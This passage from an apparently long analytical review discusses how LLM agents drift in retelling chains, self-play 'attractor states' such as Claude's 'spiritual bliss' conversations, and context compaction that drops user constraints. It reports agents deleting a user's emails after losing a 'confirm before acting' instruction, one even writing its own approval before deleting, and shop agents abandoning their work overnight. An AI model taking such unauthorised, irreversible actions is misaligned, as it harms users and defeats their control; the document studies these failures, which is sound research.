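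The instruction can also make a chain drift without settling. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) started two loops from the same sentence about music bringing people together. In one, a small DeepSeek model repeatedly made the sentence sound more natural while keeping its meaning. Successive versions had similarity scores between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original leveled off near 0.75. In the other loop, the model summarized the text and then negated its main idea. Similarity between successive versions mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. This loop did not settle within 50 rounds.

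Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the prompt controls which occurs. The experiment shows that changing the prompt can have this effect, but because it used only one model, it can't show that the model matters less. Tacheny also uses "attractor" for the center of any stable stretch in a single chain. The first loop was run from only one starting sentence, so it can't show whether other sentences would end up in the same place.

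### Passing on the important parts

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model and a task closer to an agent's summaries. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a message and told it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 rounds each for every starting text.

| Starting text | Measure | Start | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
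| News article about library repairs | Facts present, out of 26 | 26 | 8.8 |
| News article about library repairs | Length in words | 195 | About 50 |
| Ten texts about artificial sweeteners | Range of certainty scores, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.81 | 0.60 |
| Discussion of data privacy | Viewpoints present, out of 3 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Discussion of data privacy | Chains that mention trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
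| Discussion of data privacy | Share of instructional wording | 1.13% | 3.08% |

The news article mainly lost information, mostly in the first 20 rounds, after which the number of facts stayed near nine. The name of the town remained in every chain and the name of the city council in half of them, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few rounds. The text became much shorter, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model deleted facts without replacing them with generic material. Asking the model at the end to write the message for a human reader did not restore the missing facts.

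The ten texts about sweeteners all contained the same facts, but their tone ranged from very hesitant to absolutely certain. Over the rounds, the hesitant texts became firmer and the confident ones more cautious, until all ten scored near 4.4. This is good evidence for an attractor, because the texts approached the same value from both sides. The five more assertive texts began 3.06 points above the other five on average and ended 0.25 points above them. On Perez and colleagues' measure, that corresponds to a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92.

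The discussion of data privacy lost most of its viewpoints and gained numbered points and instructions. A model acting as judge rated each text from 1, for a description of views that people hold, to 5, for an analytical framework. The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. But the final ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88, close to the maximum of 1.98 possible with that average on this scale, so most chains must have ended near one extreme or the other. The average therefore describes few of them, as with the Llama models' positivity scores.

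Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested texts that contained four arguments about a policy. Arguments that people tend to find persuasive kept 25 percent of their key content on average, compared with 14 percent for weaker ones. This advantage mostly disappeared when each argument went through its own chain. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well. These results suggest that an agent's side constraint could survive in a short summary but drop out of a long one where it competes with many technical details.

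### From retold texts to an agent's summaries

A summarization prompt asks for a record of what happened, so it leaves less freedom than a request to continue a story. Perez and colleagues' results therefore suggest that an agent's summaries should show relatively weak attraction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) also suggests that instructions matter. It repeated an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, and the reported accuracy vanished without the instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". By contrast, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found characteristic end points for each model in open-ended debates between its copies.

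The sweetener texts complicate this prediction. The instruction to share the important parts restricted what the model could say, yet the level of certainty converged almost completely. The length scores in Perez and colleagues' test with minor and radical changes also suggest that a prompt can restrict one property of a text and leave another free. A summary prompt with a heading for the goal might therefore preserve the goal's topic but not its force. In the canteen example, "the lowest possible cost" could soften to "a reasonable cost", which would leave the agent more room to pursue balanced nutrition. None of these experiments tested such a change, but it would fit a pull toward moderate certainty.

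Some parts of a summary also give the model more freedom than others. Listing the changed files is a constrained task, while listing next steps is closer to continuing a text, because the model has to write something that the history does not contain. If the finding about freedom carries over, an agent's plans should drift toward the model's habits sooner than its record of the user's request does.

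None of the retold texts was a goal that a model had to act on. The closest test so far is *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, in which a chain's success depends on its notes. Eight agents play a small text game with hidden rules, one after another. Each plays one life and leaves a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, which plays by the same rules from a different starting position.

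The study compares these chains with a single agent that plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history. Across 56 games and six models, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from its history was lost in the notes. Replacing the agent after each life did not cause the loss, since new agents did just as well when they received the complete record. The length limit explained only part of it. When the writer of each note could read the records of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where it was largest. For gpt-6.1-sol, the share of a game's rules stated in the notes rose from 24 to 47 percent.

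Most of the damage therefore came from writing each note from the previous one. Telling the writers to record their evidence, revise the inherited note or keep a structured list did little to prevent this. Some rules become apparent only after several lives, so a writer who has seen one life and a short note lacks the evidence to work them out. In contrast, an agent can copy a user's goal directly from the request into its first summary. These results also concern lost knowledge, and they don't show whether the mistaken guesses in the notes lean toward what the model would have assumed without any note.

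## Where models end up when they talk to themselves

A model's own tendencies are easiest to see when it has no note to follow and no task to do. Self-play, a conversation between two copies of the same model, is one way to observe them. Both copies can read the whole conversation, whereas a model in a chain of retold texts sees only the latest version. So if self-play conversations keep ending in similar ways, forgetting earlier text can't be the reason.

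### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

The best-known example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model. The company connected two copies of the model and gave them only a short, open prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

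Word counts from 200 of these conversations show that they used similar vocabulary. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" and "dance" each appeared in at least 99 percent. Emoji use varied more, with spirals in only 16.5 percent of the conversations but 2,725 of them in a single one. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way, and it observed no other comparable state.

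When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual language, emoji and silence of the bliss state began. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other. Part of the pattern may therefore be what the model writes when a conversation has reached a natural end but the software still requires another reply.

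The state was less common when the model had a task, but it still occurred. Anthropic also ran automated tests in which the model had a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13 percent of these reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one test, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous reward-seeking behavior. Early on, the model described a criminal network with darknet nodes and a scheme for mixing cryptocurrency. Later it wrote about the "profound beauty" of understanding the system, and it ended with Buddhist phrases such as "The gateless gate stands open." The model had stopped discussing the original task, even though the instructions were still in its context.

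### Later Claude models end elsewhere

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several generations of Claude for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, with variations of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss ending in 32 percent of its conversations, and no model from the 4.5 generation onward reached it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended 66 and 57 percent of their conversations, respectively, by trading single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55 percent of its conversations finished with a circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. The average number of emoji per conversation ranged from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

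The topics changed too. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50 percent), Opus 4.6 discussed how the exchange was a performance (46 percent), and Mythos Preview discussed its own uncertainty (50 percent).

Some conversations began with the copies inventing a small task to do together, such as writing a sonnet. Anthropic found that the copies drifted away from the task within a few turns, and then either tried to say goodbye or repeated themselves. A goal that a model sets for itself can evidently disappear without any compaction, though the model has little reason to keep such a goal when no user is waiting for the result.

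The comparison ends with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on self-conversations, and neither does its September *System Card* (2026) for their successors.

### Why the percentages don't form a trend

These figures count different things, so they don't establish a steady decline from over 90 percent to under 5. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of the 2026 results, gives a second figure for Opus 4 itself, with consciousness as the most common topic in only about 35 percent of conversations.

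| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | Opus 4 | Conversations that soon turn to consciousness or the copies' own existence |
| About 35% | Opus 4 | Conversations with consciousness as the main topic |
| 32% | Opus 4.1 | Conversations that end in bliss |
| About 13% | Opus 4 | Automated tests with another task that reach bliss within 50 turns |

A conversation that opens with consciousness and then spends twenty turns on poetry counts toward the first figure but probably not the second. Neither figure measures how many conversations end in bliss. For Opus 4, Anthropic described that share only as "most" by turn 30. Commentators have nonetheless used the higher figure for conversations that reach the end state. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* gives about 100 percent as the share of conversations that progress to bliss, and Ko and Geiping give more than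 90 percent for the whole progression.

The categories also overlap. Mythos Preview's most common topic was uncertainty about its own experience, and in a typical opening message, one copy asks the other, "What's your experience like right now?" Under the broader description from 2025, many of these conversations would count as being about the models' existence and experience. The change in how conversations end is better established than the change in topic, because a page of infinity symbols is easy to tell apart from two copies arguing about how to stop.

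### A different end region for each model

Ko and Geiping tested whether models other than Claude have end points of their own, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. In self-play, they told one copy of a model to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and gave both the same lists of arguments for and against.

To compare the debates, the researchers turned each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style. They then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mostly the way a model discusses things, so two responses about different topics could still come out as similar. On this measure, all the models started in roughly the same region and moved apart over the turns, each toward its own region.

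Ko and Geiping summarized the result with a separation score:

score of A = D(A, B) / W(A)

Here W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's final responses from their center, and D(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final responses and those of B, the model closest to A. Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is distinct from that of the closest model. The scores were 4.08 for Gemini Flash, 2.39 for Qwen 3.5, 2.31 for Claude Haiku, 2.05 for GPT-4o mini, 1.84 for Claude Opus, 1.81 for GPT-4.1 nano, 1.55 for Grok 4.1 and 1.50 for Nemotron. Claude Opus's debates ran for only ten turns to save money.

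That threshold is too easy to pass. The average squared distance between two groups of points always includes the spread within each group:

D(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between the two centers)²

Dividing by W(A) gives 1 plus something that can't be negative, so no model can score below 1. Two groups with the same center and the same spread would score 2. For Nemotron, the squared distance between the centers can be at most half of its own spread. Its region could still be distinct, because 384 numbers leave plenty of room for small, consistent differences, but the score doesn't establish that it is.

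Ko and Geiping ran two checks that provide better evidence. They replaced the opposing roles with a neutral one, "discussant", and the models still moved to separate regions, so the debate format did not create the pattern. They also repeated some of the debates three times with different random choices, and the runs ended in comparable places, whereas random drift would have scattered them.

The regions also correspond to recognizable habits. A separate model scored every turn from 0 to 1 on eight traits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.33 against 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Grok was the most argumentative, scoring 0.12 on agreement, while Nemotron scored 0.84 on agreement and wrote with the most intensity. Haiku's habit matches its main topic in Anthropic's experiment, which used different prompts and measures. This is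 good evidence that the end point depends on the model and not only on the set-up.

### Unequal partners

When two different models debated, each usually moved toward the other's region. Ko and Geiping measured this movement on a scale from 0 (the model's own self-play end point) to 1 (its partner's). GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, 0.67 on average, and Claude Haiku the least, 0.27. Every partner Haiku met moved further toward Haiku than Haiku moved toward it, and Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation more often.

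When two different models talked to each other, their final responses were 24 percent closer together than in self-play, averaged over 17 pairs. The figure ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok and Gemini Flash. Some of this closeness doesn't require one model's style to influence the other's, because two models in one conversation respond to the same remarks, while two self-play debates on the same topic may develop differently. The unequal movement is harder to explain this way.

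The models also moved off the line between their self-play end points, by about 0.8 of the distance between those points. Some of this must be ordinary variation between single responses, but the result still rules out a simple average of the two models. Perez and colleagues found something similar when they alternated models in a chain of retellings.

Some models kept their assigned positions better than others. Ko and Geiping had each model fill in a questionnaire about its position after every turn. In mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral from either side, and some GPT opponents became more supportive as the debate went on. Grok kept its strongly supportive position. The instruction to support or oppose stayed in the system prompt, so every model had it in context for each reply. A model may reasonably soften its position in response to good arguments,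 though, and a questionnaire measures only what a model reports about itself.

### Which models reach the bliss state

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the bliss state in seven models from six developers. They gave the models a prompt promising "complete freedom to explore any topic", opened with "Hello!" and ran each conversation for 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read each conversation in overlapping stretches of 14 messages and assigned each stretch to one of six phases. The last two phases, spiritual convergence and compression into symbols, counted as bliss.

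Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached these phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The bliss state therefore occurs in models from several developers, but not in all models.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the bliss ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Different definitions probably explain much of the conflict. In 2026, Anthropic described the ending narrowly, as long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and festive emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues would count a calm, meditative ending, but Anthropic might not. The prompt Lopez-Sola and colleagues used also invited the models to follow whatever "calls to you", which may have encouraged a spiritual tone. They ran five conversations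 per model under this prompt, compared with Anthropic's 200.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue, not the characteristics of a particular model, because models reach it from different starting points. This is hard to accept because three of their seven models mostly stayed out of it, despite having the same prompt and opening as the others. The conversations also began alike, so they can't show what would happen after a very different opening.

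The study does show that a finished conversation affects what a model does next. With the transcript still in context, six of the models rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than without it. The models with room to improve also gave safe answers to harmful requests more often. The spiritual content may have had little to do with this, since a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

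### Agents with a memory but no task

Unlike copies of a model chatting with each other, agents have tools, notes and usually no partner. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a place to store memories, a way to message a human operator and the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles. The agent ended each cycle by writing a private note to itself, and it began the next with that note and the full history of messages and reasoning.

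Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three kinds of behavior:

| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophized about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 began by reading about ant colonies. It then devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones, and wrote code for it. It had no way to run the code, but found four bugs by reasoning through it. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its notes instead, then spent a cycle analyzing why the prediction had failed. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about an object whose parts are all replaced, to theories of consciousness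 and the meaning of finite existence.

These runs come closest to showing a trained default in an agent, and the default clearly differs between models. OpenAI's two models invented a task when they had none. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session.

The consistency within each model is less impressive than it looks in the table. Szeider ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which limits how much three runs can differ. The prompt also supplied some of the themes by describing the agent as existing in cycles and designed for exploration. The operator sometimes supplied themes too. In the Gemini run, the operator said the point was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom", and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

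### Overnight at the shop

The bliss pattern, or something very like it, also appeared in a business experiment where the agents had a goal. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent named Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. For the second phase, Anthropic added a chief executive named Seymour Cash, another agent running on the same model, to set targets and enforce discipline. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000.

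Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". The messages still sounded like business reports, and one celebrated growth from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". But the agents were no longer doing anything to increase revenue or expand their markets. Anthropic eventually dealt with the problem through "more aggressive prompting" and noted the resemblance to the bliss state.

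The case is an anecdote, and Anthropic doesn't say how many nights went this way. It also doesn't say how the shop's software stored or shortened these long exchanges, so lost memory may have contributed. The timing is still suggestive, because at night there were presumably few customers, and each agent's main source of new text was a copy of itself.

### Small biases and mutual agreement

The blogger Scott Alexander has proposed that the copies amplify a small bias. In Ko and Geiping's summary, each copy reflects its partner's positive tendencies back slightly more strongly, and the effect compounds over the turns.

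A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score the warmth of a message from 0 to 10. Each reply has 90 percent of the warmth of the message before it, plus 0.5 of its own:

next warmth = 0.9 × last warmth + 0.5

After a neutral opening, the warmth is 0.5 in the first reply, 2.6 in the seventh and 4.8 in the thirtieth. It levels off at 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, ten times the model's own contribution. If each reply carried over half of the previous reply's warmth instead of 90%, it would level off at 1. If the model were talking to a user who stuck to bookkeeping, with a warmth of 0, every reply would stay at 0.5. The formula for where the warmth levels off is the one Perez and colleagues use to locate an attractor, applied here to single replies.

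Several findings fit this account. The Opus 4 conversations escalated in stages, and those that ended after seven turns usually did not reach the bliss state. That state was less common in tests with a task and an outside auditor. Grok, the least agreeable model in the debates, mostly did not enter it in the *Worldviews* study, although that study used a later version of Grok than the debates did.

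In Ko and Geiping's neutral discussions, which assigned no roles, each model settled at its own level of support for the statements and did not become more and more extreme. In terms of the calculation, the copies adopted only part of each other's leanings, so the amplification leveled off. Amplification also doesn't explain what gets amplified. Claude Haiku's copies ended up talking about the conversation, and GPT-4.1 nano, the most easily influenced model in the debates, did not usually reach bliss with a copy of itself.

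### An assistant with no one to assist

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist focuses instead on the character the model plays. As Ko and Geiping describe this view, post-training introduces an assistant but never fully defines it, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. A user's requests normally keep the character in familiar situations. Two assistants talking to each other have nobody to help, so the gaps matter more.

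One of Opus 4's opening messages, a question about what the two should explore "without the usual context of helping or responding to human needs", fits this closely. Consciousness is an obvious subject for two characters who know little about themselves except that they are AIs. Ko and Geiping also cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how close a model is to its assistant character. Models moved away from that character in long conversations, especially when reflecting on themselves.

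This explanation is weak because it would fit almost any ending. An underspecified character could end in bliss, in single emoji or in a long goodbye. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the shop, where the two agents had names, jobs and targets. Their roles were far more specific than "assistant", though nobody had told them what to do on a quiet night.

### What training contributes

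The strongest evidence that training shapes how these conversations end is that the endings changed between generations of Claude while the experiment stayed the same. In all of those conversations, the models agreed with each other and no user was present, so these conditions can't explain why some ended in bliss and others in an argument about how to stop. The difference must have come from the models themselves, most likely from their training.

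It is less clear which part of training matters. Models from four developers reached the bliss phases, which could be because they all learn from similar texts. But Lopez-Sola and colleagues note that today's models also share similar post-training methods, and that some are trained partly on one another's outputs. In their survey's one comparison of a model before and after post-training, Llama 3.1 70B at first rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, but gave clearly lower ratings after post-training. Self-play raised other models' ratings. If post-training had lowered those models' ratings too, long conversations may partly undo its effect instead of strengthening it.

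Researchers could test this directly by running the same conversations with versions of one model saved after each stage of training. Varying how readily one partner agrees would also help. Until someone does this, the best account combines the explanations. Training gives the model a tendency, the lack of a user leaves it unchecked, and agreement between copies strengthens it.

In the calculation above, the model's own contribution is 0.5, but the conversation ends at 5. After thirty turns of mounting gratitude, the model's behavior is partly a response to the earlier messages, so the opening messages are a better guide to its default than the last ones. The bliss state is also a poor prediction of what an agent would do after losing its assigned goal, because it too depends on that buildup.

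### Convergence with nothing forgotten

Unlike the chains in iterated learning, self-play keeps the original evidence. If Hₜ is the conversation up to turn t, the process is

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + LLM(Hₜ),

where the plus sign means that the new reply is added at the end. Nothing ever leaves H. At turn 30 the model can still read the first greeting, and in a debate it can still read its instructions and every argument so far.

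An opening instruction can lose influence as the conversation grows, even though its full text is still there. Two sentences of instruction are followed by thousands of words in a style that the model produced and is inclined to continue. The debates and the 13 percent of automated tests suggest that an assigned role can weaken in this way, whereas open-ended self-play has hardly any instruction to violate.

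Compaction could weaken or strengthen such feedback. A summary that reduced thirty turns of gratitude to "the agents discussed their experience" would remove most of the text that sustained the mood, and the next stretch might start in a calmer tone. But if the summary were written in the same exalted style, it would carry the mood into a fresh context, perhaps without the original instructions. None of these experiments compared conversations with and without compaction.

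When an agent drifts over a long job, the cause may be feedback, loss or both. To separate them, researchers can run the same job twice, once with summaries and once with the complete history in a large enough context window. Drift that appears equally in both runs can't be due to the summaries. If it appears only with summaries, researchers can then look for what the summaries left out or changed.

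## What summaries drop and how the losses add up

Studies of what summaries leave out have mostly looked at side constraints. An agent that loses one can do damage that nobody can undo.

### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, gave an agent access to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that uses Pi's summarization prompt. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she described telling it "Confirm before acting" and then "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". She stopped it by killing every process on the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue thought the large inbox had triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. Before the incident, she had removed the "be proactive"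 instructions she could find in the agent's files, but she wasn't sure she had found them all. Her explanation is plausible, but it is only her interpretation of a single incident.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a mailbox of 460 emails. They asked the model to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool worked without separate approval, so only this instruction protected the emails. The mailbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and the scaffold compacted the history once, when the history passed 100,000 tokens. A script then told the agent to continue, using one of five phrases such as "Keep going", none of which authorized a deletion.

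Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterward, it deleted emails in 30. When the researchers repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, it still deleted emails in 13. In one of those sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

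The summary had lost the constraint in 75 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37 percent) and deleted nothing in the other 47. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the constraint (8 percent). Even without the constraint, an agent had no reason to delete anything if it still understood that the user had asked only for suggestions. In the session that Wang and colleagues print as an example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

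Wang and colleagues continued each of 20 runs five times, so their 100 continuations come from only 20 summaries, 15 that lost the constraint and 5 that kept it. They also had no group of agents that continued with the full history, so they can't rule out that some of the deletions would have happened at that stage of the job anyway.

### How much one summary keeps

Wang and colleagues measured this more broadly with a test suite called CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as waiting for approval before sending a message, using metric units and replying only in bullet points. They added each one to the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, introducing it with "For the rest of this session". The histories came from records of an agent using tools, long research runs and chats with ChatGPT. After each history was compacted, a model judged whether the result still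 included the constraint. Its verdict matched a human's on all 50 examples that both checked.

On average, 17 percent of the constraints survived, weighting all 24 results equally. Six of those results come from two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small model rates as unimportant. Both lost nearly all the constraints, and without them the average is 23 percent. The table gives the share of constraints that the summaries kept.

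| Summarizer | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Anthropic's | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Anthropic's | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi's | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi's | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did best even though its histories were more than twice as long. Pi's prompt, which has a heading for constraints, helped with tool use and research but not with chats. To make the chat histories long enough, the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first one could easily look like part of a finished task. The chat results are therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves on a single job.

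Summaries lose more information when the history is longer, partly because they hardly grow with it. On the tool-use records, gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt summarized a 10,000-token history in 672 tokens and a 100,000-token history in 857. The best retention on these records was about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the histories got longer.

Summaries also drop early constraints more often than late ones, so an instruction that a user gives at the start of a job is the most likely to be lost. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of constraints from the start of a 100,000-token tool-use record, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the end. At 50,000 tokens, it kept 59, 70 and 81 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between the constraint and the request for a summary, which comes at the end. Shortening the history brings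 an early constraint much closer to that request but hardly moves a late one.

Emphasizing a constraint or stating how long it applies makes a summary somewhat more likely to keep it. On the tool-use records, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 24 percent of plainly worded constraints. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised this to 38 percent, adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36 percent, and using both phrases raised it to 37 percent. Repeating a constraint in several messages also helped, but most of the gain came within ten repetitions.

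A rule that researchers insert into an unrelated history may be unusually easy to drop, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints from GitHub issues, which are requests and bug reports for software projects, along with the records of agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 percent, because agents sometimes restated a constraint while they worked.

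### Constraints in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues found much less loss in real use. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded work between programmers and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints stated by users that still applied at the time of compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them according to one judge, and 75.5 percent according to a second judge from another developer.

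The summarizers probably account for much of the difference. The real sessions ran in Claude Code, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models. Those models also wrote shorter summaries, which can hold fewer rules. They cut 100,000 tokens to fewer than 900, or under 1 percent of the original, while Anthropic assumes a summary of about 12 percent in its sample session.

The summaries dropped some kinds of constraint far more often than others. They lost 6 percent of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36 percent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37 percent of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. Under the second judge, process instructions had a higher loss rate than exclusions, but both rates were still far above the rate for feature requirements. Process constraints also tended to fare worst in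 CONPACT.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, and that constraints are needed "only to continue correctly". Their data fit this hypothesis but don't test it directly. Another possible explanation is that constraints appear less often in the history than unfinished work does. A half-built feature keeps appearing in recent edits and test results, but an instruction to leave the login page alone produces no edits or results that would mention it again.

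### From one summary to thirty

An agent on a long job may summarize its context many times, and each summary can drop a rule. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, cites a report of 59 compactions in 26 days from someone who kept one conversation per project.

Salle and colleagues tracked three rules through such a series on ProgramBench. In this test, an agent gets a command-line program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The rules are that the agent must not copy the original into its submission, use the internet, or wrap the original instead of writing its own program. They appear only in the user's first message, so after the first compaction the agent has them in context only if its summary restates them.

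The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, even though OpenCode's prompt calls for constraints. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. A model labeled which rules were missing, and a person who labeled 110 of the summaries without seeing the model's labels mostly agreed with it. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, the model had marked a rule as present that the person considered missing, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

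The models differed greatly:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 | Compactions per run at a threshold of 160,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 27.7 |

The last column shows why the series needs to be read with care. The models that lose the most rules also compact most often, so they dominate the later positions. Even if each model's losses stayed constant from one summary to the next, the average would rise from 1.67, with equal shares of the three models, to 2.73 once only GPT-5.3-Codex remained. This change in the mix of models can hardly explain the whole increase, though. With constant losses, a first average of 0.92 would require Claude Opus 4.6 to supply at least two thirds of first compactions, which is unlikely because it compacted the least of the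 three and the researchers planned equal numbers of runs. After the 28th compaction, too few runs remain for a reliable average.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested more constraints over fewer rounds. They scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation, stating each one once. The decisions included a retry limit of 7 instead of 3 and a client's veto of the database Redis. They then had the model summarize the conversation, continue the work and summarize again. The model retained 91 percent of the constraints after one round, 62 percent after two and 46 percent after three, averaged over five repetitions. These figures don't measure what the model does in place of a lost constraint.

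### How fast the losses accumulate

Information theory fixes the direction of these curves but not their speed. *ConCise* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions through repeated searches, treats a running summary as a chain. If R stands for the original rules and Sₙ for the nth summary, and the agent never meets the rules again elsewhere, then

I(R; Sₙ₊₁) ≤ I(R; Sₙ),

where I measures how much a summary reveals about the rules. The amount can't rise, but it can stay the same if the model copies the rules exactly.

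Neither set of results fits the simplest assumption about the speed of loss, that each round keeps the same share p of what is left, so that pⁿ remains after n rounds. In the next table, the third column gives the average share kept per round since the row above, and the fourth gives what would remain if the first round's rate had continued.

| Study and round | Share kept | Survival per round | Expected at the first round's rate |
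|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| ProgramBench, 10 | 36% | 93% | 3% |
| ProgramBench, 15 | 20% | 89% | 0.4% |
| ProgramBench, 30 | 12% | 97% | Under 0.1% |
| Zahn and Chana, 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Zahn and Chana, 2 | 62% | 68% | 83% |
| Zahn and Chana, 3 | 46% | 74% | 75% |

On ProgramBench, the first summary did far more damage than any later one. One likely reason is that the first summarizer has to pick the rules out of a very long history, while later ones find the surviving rules in a short text near the top of the context, where they are easier to copy.

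Averaging over different models and rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of all rules have a 50 percent chance of surviving each round and the other half a 95 percent chance. After one round 72.5 percent are left, and after ten rounds 30 percent. The average survival rate rises from 72.5 percent in the first round to about 91 percent per round over the next nine because the fragile rules disappear early, even though each rule's own chance of surviving stays the same. Late positions also overrepresent the models that lose the most, so the slowdown within a fixed group of models may be even stronger than it appears in the table.

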